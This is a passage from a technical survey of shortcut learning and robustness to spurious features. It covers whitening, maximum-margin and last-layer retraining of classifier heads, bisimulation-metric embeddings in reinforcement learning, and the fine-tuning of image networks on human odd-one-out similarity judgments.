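
One proposed remedy is whitening, which gives every component variance 1 before the head is trained and needs no labels for the spurious feature. In a simulation, the spurious feature was five times the size of the core feature, the two agreed in 90% of training examples, and there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. Whitening raised accuracy to nearly 100% on data where the two features were unrelated.

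But whitening would undo the protection that a metric embedding offers, because it also enlarges a spurious feature that starts out small. For the case with more noise dimensions than examples, Holstege and colleagues prove a limit for the weights after whitening. Write ρ for the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute in training, and σ² for the noise variance in each feature. The spurious feature's contribution to the score, relative to the core feature's, then approaches

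ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

The ratio does not depend on the original size of the spurious feature. With σ = 0.1, it is 0.02 when the two agree in 90% of examples and 0.33 when they agree in 99.5%, and it approaches 1 as agreement becomes perfect. Whitening therefore helps most when the spurious feature is large and the two disagree fairly often.

### What a few exceptions can do

Now add one training example to each class in which the features disagree. The weights must satisfy both

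w₁α + w₂β ≥ 1 and w₁α − w₂β ≥ 1

Adding these gives w₁α ≥ 1, so the solution with the smallest norm is w₁ = 1/α and w₂ = 0. The spurious weight w₂ is zero for any β, even if the spurious feature matches the label in a million other examples, because the hard-margin solution depends on which constraints are present and not on how many examples impose each one.

Heads with an ℓ2 penalty behave differently. Suppose 1% of the examples in each class disagree, and the head minimises the average logistic loss plus 0.01‖w‖². With α = 1 and β = 2, the disagreeing examples get a score of about −1.1, so the head misclassifies them. With β = 0.5, their score is about 1.9, and the head classifies them correctly. Stopping early has a similar effect to the penalty. When β = 2, the first step of gradient descent from zero, without the penalty, gives weights in the ratio 1 to 1.96, so the head follows the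 spurious feature. Further training would correct this, but it can take very long. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layers of real networks and found that convergence to the maximum-margin solution was extremely slow, and that the smallest margin over the training data was a poor guide to accuracy on the difficult groups.

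Exceptions to a shortcut can fail to help even under a hard margin if the embedding contains many noisy dimensions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied inputs of the form (Bz, y, δ), where y is the label, z is a shortcut that usually equals y, B is its scale, and δ is random noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. The second coordinate alone is enough to classify every example correctly. Yet with 300 dimensions, B = 10 and 1,000 training examples, about 90% of which had z = y, a linear model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data where z usually differed from y.

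The model had memorised the exceptions. Each example has its own noise vector, and in many dimensions these vectors are almost at right angles. The head can therefore add a multiple of each exception's noise vector to its weights, which corrects that example while barely changing the scores of the rest. The weights can be much smaller this way than if the head used the core feature. For example, with 1,000 examples, 10 exceptions, 1,000 noise dimensions and B = 10, the weights of a head that combines the shortcut with memorised noise need a squared length of about 0.2, compared with 1 for a head that uses the core feature alone. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the exceptions are few enough and B and the number of dimensions are large enough. This can happen even with fewer dimensions than examples.

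A metric embedding would exclude the noise along with the shortcut. In the experiment's 300 dimensions, the noise alone typically puts two inputs with the same core feature about 24 apart, while changing the core feature moves an input by only 2. If ε were well below 2, the embedding would contain neither a strong shortcut nor enough noise for a model to memorise exceptions easily.

The maximum margin isn't the only reason that heads prefer common features. Puli and colleagues proposed losses that penalise overly large margins, but Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that as one such penalty grows, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches that of a network trained with squared error. That boundary can still favour the shortcut. They model the data as clusters. If the cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles, a cluster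 with share π of the data gets the output

π / (V + π)

at its centre, where V is the average variance within clusters in each direction and the correct output is 1. With V = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 0.31 and one with 5% gets only 0.05. With V = 0.01, they get 0.98 and 0.83. Small clusters of exceptions therefore have far more influence when inputs within a cluster are nearly alike. If each cluster corresponds to one content value, a small ε keeps V small.

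### Predictive features and available ones

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that can lead a network to rely on a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature, which depends on factors such as its scale. They generated data from a core feature and a shortcut, multiplied each by its own scale, and compared trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier. When the shortcut's scale was large enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

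Linear models were relatively unbiased in these tests, which seems to conflict with the maximum-margin example. The difference probably comes from the data. In these tests, the core feature was right only 90% of the time and the classes overlapped, so no line separated them perfectly. There is then a single best linear classifier, and doubling a feature's scale halves its weight. In the maximum-margin example, many heads fit the training data perfectly, and feature scale determines which one is chosen.

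This exposes a weakness in the Lipschitz argument. If smudges hide the month in some notices, a linear head trained without a penalty will use the typeface. Shrinking the typeface coordinate a thousandfold only makes the head's weight on it a thousand times larger. L grows as ε shrinks, so Lε need not fall. Small distances keep a head from relying on spurious features only if something limits its weights, such as a penalty, a short training run or a tie between heads that fit equally well.

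Adding a hidden layer with ReLU or another nonlinear function produced the bias. Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this rule, the network would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale was more than 1.24 times the other's. The derivation assumes little variation within each class, so the exact threshold may not hold in practice.

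In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network favoured the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water so that the background usually matched the kind of bird. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. These results support the idea that a spurious feature has less influence when it is less prominent, although the changes were to the inputs rather than the embedding.

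### Where the argument fails

The bound doesn't apply if only a subspace of the embedding tracks the content, because the embedding can encode the typeface outside that subspace. The bound holds again if the head receives only the projection onto the subspace, but the head then can't use anything else in the embedding. Finding the subspace also requires inputs in which typeface and month vary independently.

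A spurious feature can also be one of the content variables that the embedding tracks. Suppose a council sorts notices into indoor and outdoor events, and all of last year's outdoor events fell between April and September. An embedding that tracks both the venue and the month does not weaken the month, so the head can still use it. General-purpose embeddings are especially prone to this problem because they have to serve many tasks. The weights in the content metric then have the same role as α and β. Lowering the month's weight makes the venue more influential, but whoever chooses the weights has to know in advance that the month is less reliable.

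If content and nuisance vary together in training, the encoder may learn the wrong distances without any sign of error. Suppose it recognises most months by their names but tells June from July by the typeface. On last year's notices its distances are exact, so ε appears to be 0. This year the June notices use the typeface it associates with July, so it places them at July and the head assigns them to the wrong half of the year. The bound applies only to inputs for which ε holds, so researchers need to measure ε on inputs that combine every month with every typeface. The proofs about separating content from style similarly require training pairs that vary the style.

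Finally, the property may hold at one layer and not at a later one. L must then cover everything between that layer and the answer. If each of ten later layers can double a distance, L can be 1,024 before counting the head. In the two-feature example, a layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 40 raises β from 0.05 to 2, which lowers the score on disagreeing cases from about 1 to −0.6.

### Where shortcuts sit in vision networks

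Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks partly on clean data and partly on skewed data to find out which layers are responsible for a shortcut. In the skewed data, a faint handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures indicated the class, the background in Waterbirds indicated the kind of bird, and gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, indicated whether the person had blond hair. These features did not predict the label in the clean data. In the more heavily skewed versions, the researchers replaced 127 of every 128 pictures with one in which the feature matched the label.

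Training on skewed data greatly increased errors on clean test pictures. ResNet-18's error rate rose from 4.3% to 25.3% with the more visible digits, from 2.1% to 18.2% on Waterbirds and from 5.9% to 19.4% on CelebA. Tsoy and Konstantinov then divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks of layers, the last of which was the linear head, and trained two copies together. The copies shared some blocks, and one copy's remaining blocks learned from the other kind of data.

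The next table gives the share of the extra error that occurred when the head and the earlier layers learned from different data. The ranges cover the four kinds of network.

| Dataset | Clean layers, skewed head | Skewed layers, clean head |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digits | about 0% | about 20–25% |
| Waterbirds | 0–1% | 20–33% |
| CelebA | 0–18% | 12–33% |

The middle column is fairly direct evidence that the embedding affects which features a head uses. Heads trained on heavily skewed pictures hardly relied on the digit or the background when the earlier layers had been trained on clean ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured accuracy rather than distances, and they trained those earlier layers in the ordinary way, so the result doesn't show that distances have to match the content. It does support the more general idea that a suitable embedding reduces a head's reliance on spurious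 features.

Shortcuts were spread across blocks, and their location varied. Earlier blocks mostly encoded the spurious feature, and later ones, especially the head, stopped using the core feature. In DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the digits, while the fifth accounted for 59% of the encoding of gender. The blocks also interacted, so their separate contributions did not add up to 100%. Testing distances at only one layer could therefore miss much of how the network handles a spurious feature.

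### Is the property necessary?

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, define a non-spurious representation as one that captures features that are sufficient causes of the label. They measure this with Judea Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which is roughly the probability that switching a feature on would produce the label in a case where both were absent. For the label "dog", a dog's face in a picture passes this test but grass does not. The definition doesn't involve distance, so one-hot months would pass for the half-year label even though the distances between them don't reflect the calendar.

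Experiments on last-layer retraining are evidence that distances need not track content. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally on skewed data, then replaced the head with a new linear one trained on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group. A group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. They left the rest of the network unchanged. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group and the average accuracy, with the average weighted by how common each group was in training.

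| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | mention of a group such as Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

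The networks had therefore learned the core features but weighted them badly. One network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4%, which rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Decodability, the weakest condition on an embedding, can be enough when a new head is trained on balanced data, because exceptions are then common enough to remove the spurious weight, however large the spurious feature is.

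Retraining the head cannot recover a core feature that the earlier layers have not learned well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder core feature in the bottom half. When the 0 or 1 matched the label in every training picture, they could still decode the core feature accurately if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. Retraining the head also did not remove an ImageNet-trained network's preference for texture over shape. When the two conflicted, the network followed shape in 21.4% of cases before the head was retrained on pictures without reliable texture, and in 34.0% afterwards. A whole network trained on such pictures followed shape in 81.4% of cases.

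Hill and colleagues later found that retraining the head on held-out data gave large improvements when that data had a better balance of groups than the training set, and none when the balance was the same. This did not support their initial hypothesis that the embeddings of each class collapse together on training data but stay spread out on held-out data, which would let a new head find a better margin. Earlier researchers had seen improvements even when the held-out set appeared to be as unbalanced as the training data. Two methods that had seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first head got wrong.

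Last-layer retraining needs balanced data for every new task, because the embedding still contains the spurious feature. A metric embedding instead needs inputs that vary content and nuisance separately when researchers train the encoder or check ε. After that, a head with limited weights could learn a new task from skewed data alone, as long as new inputs stay within the conditions where ε holds.

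## Does training on behavioural distance make agents ignore distractions?

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to build embeddings that barely change when nuisance variables do. An agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, chooses an action and gets a number called a reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, a sum of future rewards in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The policy's input is usually an embedding of the observation, so the policy serves as the head.

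Under behavioural distance, two observations are close if they lead to similar rewards, both immediately and later, so nobody has to name a content variable such as the month.

### A distance made from rewards

Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup turned this idea into the bisimulation metric in 2004. For observations x and x′,

d(x, x′) = max over actions a of [ |R(x, a) − R(x′, a)| + γ W(P(x, a), P(x′, a)) ]

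where R is the reward and P is the probability distribution of the next observation. W is the Wasserstein distance. To compute it, we pair up the possible next observations from the two distributions so that the average distance d within pairs is as small as possible. Strictly speaking, d is a pseudometric.

The definition is recursive because W depends on d, but we can compute d by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The distances converge because γ is below 1.

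Suppose a robot can be far from its charger, near it, or docked. Its only action moves it from far to near and from near to docked, where it stays. The reward is 1 when docked and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. A screen behind the robot shows red or blue at random at each step.

| Pair of observations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position, different screen colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
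| Docked and near | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Near and far | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Docked and far | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Two observations that differ only in the screen give the same reward. They also lead to the same next position, so we can pair their next observations by position, with zero distance within each pair. The distance between the original two therefore stays at zero. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* for any distraction that changes independently of the agent's state and actions and does not affect the reward.

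An embedding can match these distances exactly by placing docked at 0, near at 1 and far at 1.9 on a line. Adjacent positions are closer together farther from the charger, because γ shrinks the effect of a distant reward. In a longer corridor, the positions 10 and 11 steps from the charger would be only 0.35 apart. The distances in this example equal the differences in expected return, which is 10 when docked, 9 when near and 8.1 when far. In general, the difference in return can be smaller than the bisimulation distance but not larger.

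### Fitting embeddings to the distance

Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical for a robot whose joints can move by any amount. Pablo Samuel Castro's 2020 version instead averages the reward and next-observation distribution over the actions chosen by the agent's current policy. This makes the distance easier to estimate but weakens the guarantee about distractions.

Luo and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail even for an optimal policy. For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 0.9 now and nothing now followed by a reward of 1 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, both choices are worth 0.9, so an optimal policy could take the first when the screen is red and the second when it is blue. The immediate rewards then differ by 0.9 and the next states are 1 apart, so the distance between the red and blue observations is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, even though they differ only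 in screen colour.

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Amy Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), trains an encoder Ψ on the policy-based distance. Its main loss for a pair of observations is

( ‖Ψ(x) − Ψ(x′)‖₁ − |r − r′| − γ W₂ )²

where r and r′ are the rewards the agent received, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. A second network predicts the next embedding as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviations σ. The distance between two such predictions is

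W₂ = √(‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖σ − σ′‖²)

During each update, DBC holds the last two terms of the loss fixed and changes only the current embeddings to match them. This imitates one round of the hand calculation.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC with natural videos playing behind simulated robots, a setup that became the usual test for later methods. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) credited DBC with a powerful ability to ignore such distractions but found weaknesses in its loss.

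One difference between the loss and the definition is that the loss compares sampled rewards, while the definition compares average rewards. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions, with rewards 0 and 1. Two observations of the same state then have the same average reward, but |r − r′| averages 0.5 over samples. RAP, a 2022 method by Jianda Chen and Sinno Pan, corrects this by subtracting the variances of both rewards from their mean squared difference, then taking the square root. Here the mean squared difference is 0.5 and each variance is 0.25, so the corrected difference is √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.

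MICo, which Castro and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids the search for the best pairing by pairing next observations at random. This takes less computation, but an observation can then have a positive distance to itself. If the next state gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and the episode then ends, two independent draws differ half the time, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the self-distance is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

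### Why embeddings collapse or explode

The distances depend on rewards, so they carry no information until the agent finds a nonzero reward. Until then, the target for each pair is γ times the distance between the next embeddings. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds shrink all distances to about 0.5% of their original size, and eventually every observation has the same embedding. The policy then gets the same input for every observation, which makes the first reward harder to find.

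Embeddings can also explode. DBC computes its target from predicted next embeddings. It trains its prediction network to match the real ones, but its losses don't limit how large embeddings or predictions can grow, so prediction errors can build up. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the predictions are always 2% farther apart than the current embeddings. Each round then multiplies distances by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, and a thousand rounds multiply them by about 17,000.

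Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent explosion with a limit that follows from the definition. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, no two observations can be farther apart than

(R_max − R_min) / (1 − γ)

In the charger example this limit is 10. Restricting the length of every embedding to half the limit ensures that no pair exceeds it.

To keep the embeddings from all becoming the same, the method adds two sources of information that don't depend on the task's own rewards. The agent gets a bonus when its prediction of the next embedding is wrong, which encourages it to explore. A second network is trained to identify the agent's action from two successive embeddings, which is impossible if all embeddings are the same. The resulting method reportedly solved difficult control tasks with distractions on which earlier methods failed. Since these additions also shape the encoder, this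 result does not show how much the behavioural distance contributed.

### Separating the distance from everything else

To answer that question, Luo and colleagues compared five methods that fit embeddings to a behavioural distance with two that do not. All seven use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy together with an estimate of future return. One baseline is SAC alone. The other, DeepMDP, adds a reward-prediction loss and a self-prediction loss, which trains the network to predict the next embedding from the current embedding and the action.

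The tasks came from the DeepMind Control suite, in which simulated bodies balance poles, walk, hop or turn objects. In 20 tasks the agent received measurements of the body, such as joint angles, and in 14 it received images. The researchers added these distractions:

- From 2 to 128 random numbers joined the measurements, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 8.
- In a harder version, a random matrix mixed the 32 random numbers with the measurements, so that each input number contained some of both.
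- In the images, photographs, videos or random pixels replaced the background, which covered between 93% and 99.7% of the picture.

The combinations of task and setting, including clean backgrounds and tests on unseen backgrounds, totalled 370. Each had 12 training runs for measurements or 5 for images.

Earlier researchers had mostly reported returns, which can rise for many reasons. Luo and colleagues also measured how well an encoder filters distractions. For each observation, they drew others with the same task-relevant state but a new distraction, and called the average embedding distance to these Pos. They called the average distance to other observations from the agent's experience Neg. The denoising factor is

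(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If changing the distraction moves an embedding by 1 on average and the embeddings of other observations are 3 away, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that ignores distractions completely has a factor of 1.

The denoising factor measures only part of what a metric embedding requires. One-hot vectors for docked, near and far would also have a factor of 1, so a high factor doesn't show that the remaining distances match the bisimulation metric.

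SimSR, a 2022 method by Hongyu Zang and colleagues, did best in both reward and denoising in most tasks when random numbers were added to the measurements. It fits the cosine distance between embeddings to a distance like MICo's, uses self-prediction, and scales every embedding to length 1. Luo and colleagues then added layer normalisation to the encoders' outputs. This gives each embedding's coordinates a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a learned rescaling and shift.

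The next table averages the rewards they report for six tasks with 32 random numbers of standard deviation 8. The maximum reward is 1,000. DBC-normed is DBC with the limit on embedding length but not the other two remedies.

| Method | Behavioural distance | Prediction losses | Average reward | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | none | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | reward, next embedding | 364 | 790 |
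| DBC | yes | reward, next embedding | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | reward, next embedding | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | none | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | reward, next embedding | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | next embedding | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average score and brought it level with SimSR, although DeepMDP has no loss for behavioural distance. On the hardest version of a task in which a finger turns an object, DeepMDP's reward rose from 168 to 926, while SimSR got 917. DBC adds a distance loss to the same two prediction losses that DeepMDP uses, and its average was much lower. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, its performance in noisy tasks dropped sharply.

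SimSR's success is also doubtful evidence that its learned metric is accurate. SimSR uses cosine distance, which cannot exceed 2, but with γ = 0.99 and rewards that vary by 1, the behavioural distance could be as large as 100. SimSR therefore cannot always match its target.

To isolate the distance loss, Luo and colleagues trained a second encoder alongside an ordinary SAC agent. The agent collected the data and the second encoder did not affect its behaviour, so all methods could learn from observations gathered in the same way, and the researchers could train the second encoder on one loss at a time. In the six tasks, distance losses alone filtered out some of the noise, but self-prediction alone filtered out more. Layer normalisation substantially improved self-prediction's denoising factor but helped the distance losses only modestly. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally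 did not improve denoising further.

Self-prediction is particularly well suited to removing random noise. If an embedding contains the current step's noise, the next embedding will contain fresh noise that no network can predict, so dropping the noise lowers the loss. In a video, each frame largely determines the next, so an encoder could keep the background and still predict it accurately. The isolated result for random noise is therefore weaker evidence about video backgrounds.

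### What happened with images

RAP had the highest rewards in most of the image tasks, but this may have little to do with behavioural distance. Luo and colleagues note that RAP's published settings give part of its distance a weight of only one millionth, which "almost disables metric learning". SAC and DeepMDP also did well, and DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods.

Most earlier researchers tested agents with grey videos in the background, which was too easy to separate the methods. Even for plain SAC, these videos were not much harder than a clean background, and switching from the training videos to unseen grey ones reduced its reward only slightly. Colour videos caused larger drops, and random pixels were the hardest background in the comparison without unseen videos.

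All seven methods had trouble when training used one fixed background photograph and testing used another. We would expect this, because if the background never changes in training, the loss never compares two observations with the same state and different backgrounds. An encoder can then have a perfect training loss and still respond to the background. For the same reason, some content–style methods need pairs in which the style varies.

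The task was also hard for agents when the random numbers were mixed with the measurements. Rewards fell for every method as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation, though DeepMDP and SimSR remained relatively robust.

The study covers one base algorithm and mostly locomotion, so behavioural distance might help more elsewhere. Within those limits, the comparison is strong evidence that normalisation and self-prediction produced most of the gains. The distance loss also slows updates. With image inputs, each DBC update took about 2.0 times as long as a SAC update, compared with 1.4 times for DeepMDP.

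### Newer distances

Two methods from 2026 try to improve the distance itself. One of them, PAMD by Roh and colleagues, replaces the fixed distance between embeddings with one that weights directions differently for each pair. They tested it by changing only the distance in a version of DBC that predicts a single next embedding instead of a distribution. The average return rose from 350 to 524 for a running cheetah, from 33 to 181 for a hopping leg, and from 630 to 860 for a finger that spins an object. In the family of methods that includes MICo and SimSR, PAMD reached 878 on the cheetah task, compared with 778 for SimSR.

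The researchers also tested whether the encoder, rather than the distance function, was learning the target distances. They froze an encoder and trained only the distance function on stored experience. An unconstrained network quickly fitted the target distances even with fixed embeddings, while PAMD's error levelled off well above zero. When the encoder was trained too, PAMD fitted the target distances about as well as the unconstrained network.

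Most of these tests had clean backgrounds. In one test with colour-shifted videos behind the cheetah, PAMD lost less reward than DBC and still scored clearly higher. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task. Roh and colleagues also did not compare PAMD with self-prediction alone, so the question raised by the 2025 study remains open.

PAMD's distance also gives a weaker guarantee about the policy's input, because the policy receives the embedding rather than the weighted distance. If the distance function weights a direction by 0.0001, two embeddings can be 1 apart along that direction but only 0.01 apart in PAMD's distance. Information about the background could therefore remain in the embedding while the loss is small, and a policy sensitive to that direction could still use it.

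*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses collapse when rewards are rare. Its method, TEB, replaces the reward difference with the difference between two predicted rewards, each drawn from a Gaussian whose standard deviation has a fixed minimum. Even if all true rewards are zero, two draws with standard deviation σ differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ, so the target distances don't all shrink to zero.

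However, this random difference is just as large for two observations of the same state with different backgrounds. It prevents collapse, but it also removes the exact zero distance that makes the bisimulation metric ignore distractions. The learned averages are more useful because they estimate discounted rewards over several steps, so they can distinguish a state close to a reward from one that is not.

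TEB also encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for moving further from an average of recent experience. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the distance of state s from that average. In theory, a bonus of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

In MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the method's best success rates were 87.9% for pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% for pushing one back, higher than those of all the methods it was compared with. Each task had three training runs. Removing the distance-based training of the encoder reduced performance in most of the tasks examined, and predicted rewards mostly worked better than true ones.

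In mazes without rewards, TEB's agents visited 87% of one map, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. On the map with a bottleneck, the lead was only 47% to 46%. The maze agents received their coordinates directly and did not train an encoder on the distance, so these results are about exploration, not whether agents ignore distractions. Liang and colleagues did not measure how far a change of background moves an embedding.

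### Distractions that go with reward

In every setting that Luo and colleagues tested, the distraction was independent of the reward by design. Spurious features, by contrast, predict something relevant to the learner's task.

Suppose the screen in the charger example is red whenever the robot is docked, green when it is near and blue when it is far. An encoder that uses only the colour can output 0, 1 and 1.9, and match every distance in the training data. The true bisimulation distance between two docked observations with different screen colours is still zero, but the training data contains no such pair. If the screen later turns red while the robot is far away, the encoder will output 0, as if the robot were docked. If the colours were random during training, the distance loss would penalise this error.

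Random colours don't help if the training reward depends on the screen. Suppose the reward for docking is 1.5 in front of a red screen and 1 in front of a blue one. The two docked observations are then 0.5 apart, because their rewards differ by 0.5 and the next colour doesn't depend on the current one. By this definition, the colour is part of the content while the robot is docked. An exact metric embedding has to preserve it, and will still do so after the reward for docking becomes the same for both colours.

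## Does training on human similarity judgments or label distance improve robustness?

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers have taken distances from human similarity judgments or numerical labels instead of rewards. For example, someone comparing notices by date can ignore their typeface, and the number of days between two date labels doesn't depend on typeface. Researchers hope that a network trained on such distances will also be unaffected by typeface.

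### Turning choices into distances

People find it hard to rate similarity with a number, and two people may use the same scale differently. An odd-one-out task avoids this by asking people which of three images differs most from the other two. Their choice implies that the remaining two are closer to each other than either is to the one they picked. The THINGS dataset contains millions of these choices about images of 1,854 kinds of object. Some choices are obvious, as with a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree on less clear sets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of this disagreement, even an ideal model could match only about 67% of individual answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

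Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, model the probability that a person treats images a and b as the closest pair as

exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

where S_ab is the similarity of the two embeddings. For similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities of the three pairs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers can then adjust the embeddings to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Some adjustment is necessary, because networks that classify images better don't automatically agree more with people. Across the networks in the study, accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.099 with agreement on odd-one-out choices.

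A triplet loss is another way to use the same answers. For an anchor A, a similar item P and a dissimilar item N, it is

max(‖A − P‖² − ‖A − N‖² + α, 0)

where α is a margin. With α = 1 and squared distances of 4 to P and 4.5 to N, the loss is 0.5. Once N is at a squared distance of 5 or more, the loss is zero, and moving N further away makes no difference. The loss therefore enforces the order of the distances but not their sizes.

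Choice probabilities carry more information. If 67% of people choose one pair and 24% another, those pairs' similarities must differ by about 1. But adding the same amount to all three similarities leaves the probabilities unchanged, so fitting the probabilities doesn't directly make embedding distances proportional to anything.

### Fitting networks to people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used human choices to reshape the embeddings of several image networks. When *Nature* published the work in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the method improves robustness and generalization. The method, AligNet, has four steps:

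1. Fit a teacher to the choices in THINGS. The researchers took the embeddings of SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on images and text, and learned a linear map and a shift that reproduced people's choices and their uncertainty. A penalty kept the map close to a plain rescaling, to preserve which images were near neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. Group the ImageNet training images by their positions in the teacher's embedding, and draw 10 million triplets. Each has two images from one group and one from another.
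3. Use the teacher's similarities to calculate the probability of each pair in a triplet.
4. Fine-tune other networks, called students, to give nearly the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Each triplet contained three broadly different things, three things of the same kind, or two images from one category and one from another. The table gives the range of agreement across seven students.

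| Triplets | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things of the same kind | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two categories | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

Two of the scores for models are higher than those for people because the researchers compared each model with the majority answer, but compared one person with the majority of the others.

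The human judgments were important for this agreement. The researchers also trained students on triplets from the original SigLIP teacher, which had not been fitted to people's choices. For broadly different things, a standard vision transformer (ViT-B) improved from 36% to 56% with the original teacher and to 68% with the fitted one. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, fell from 57% to 49% with the original teacher but rose to 69% with the fitted one.

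Distances also changed as intended. Images from the same broad category, such as animals, generally moved closer together, and images from different categories moved apart. In the original ViT-B, pictures of lizards lay near some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. After fine-tuning, they were closer to other animals. This suggests the network gave less weight to features such as background, but the researchers did not test this by placing the same lizard on different backgrounds.

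### What changed under distribution shift

Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. In the BREEDS tests, the classifier might learn to label Dalmatians as dogs and then have to label poodles as dogs too. Fine-tuning improved accuracy for every type of network on all four tests.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because BREEDS and AligNet both take their images from ImageNet. The triplets can therefore teach a network that poodles resemble Dalmatians before the test begins. Consistent with this, a network that started from random weights and trained only on the triplets did as well as the pretrained students on two of the four tests. But it classified only about 27% of ImageNet pictures correctly when given one example per class, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP network of the same size.

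Across six variations on the ImageNet test set, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average. The largest gains, averaging 5.6 points and reaching 9.5, were on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people do not. On corrupted images and on artistic renditions such as sketches, the average gains were only 1.8% and 1.4%, and the SigLIP networks became slightly worse. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger network, fine-tuning had a negligible or harmful effect across these tests.

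These tests all measure general robustness. None changes one known spurious feature while keeping the content fixed, so they don't measure how much the networks rely on such features.

They also do not isolate the effect of human distances. The comparison between the fitted and original teachers comes closest, but it used one-shot classification, where each class has a single training example. Students of the fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. However, both kinds of student improved on the original networks by much more than they differed from each other, so most of the gain came from the teacher network and the method of training students on it. The effect of human distances could be larger or smaller under distribution shift.

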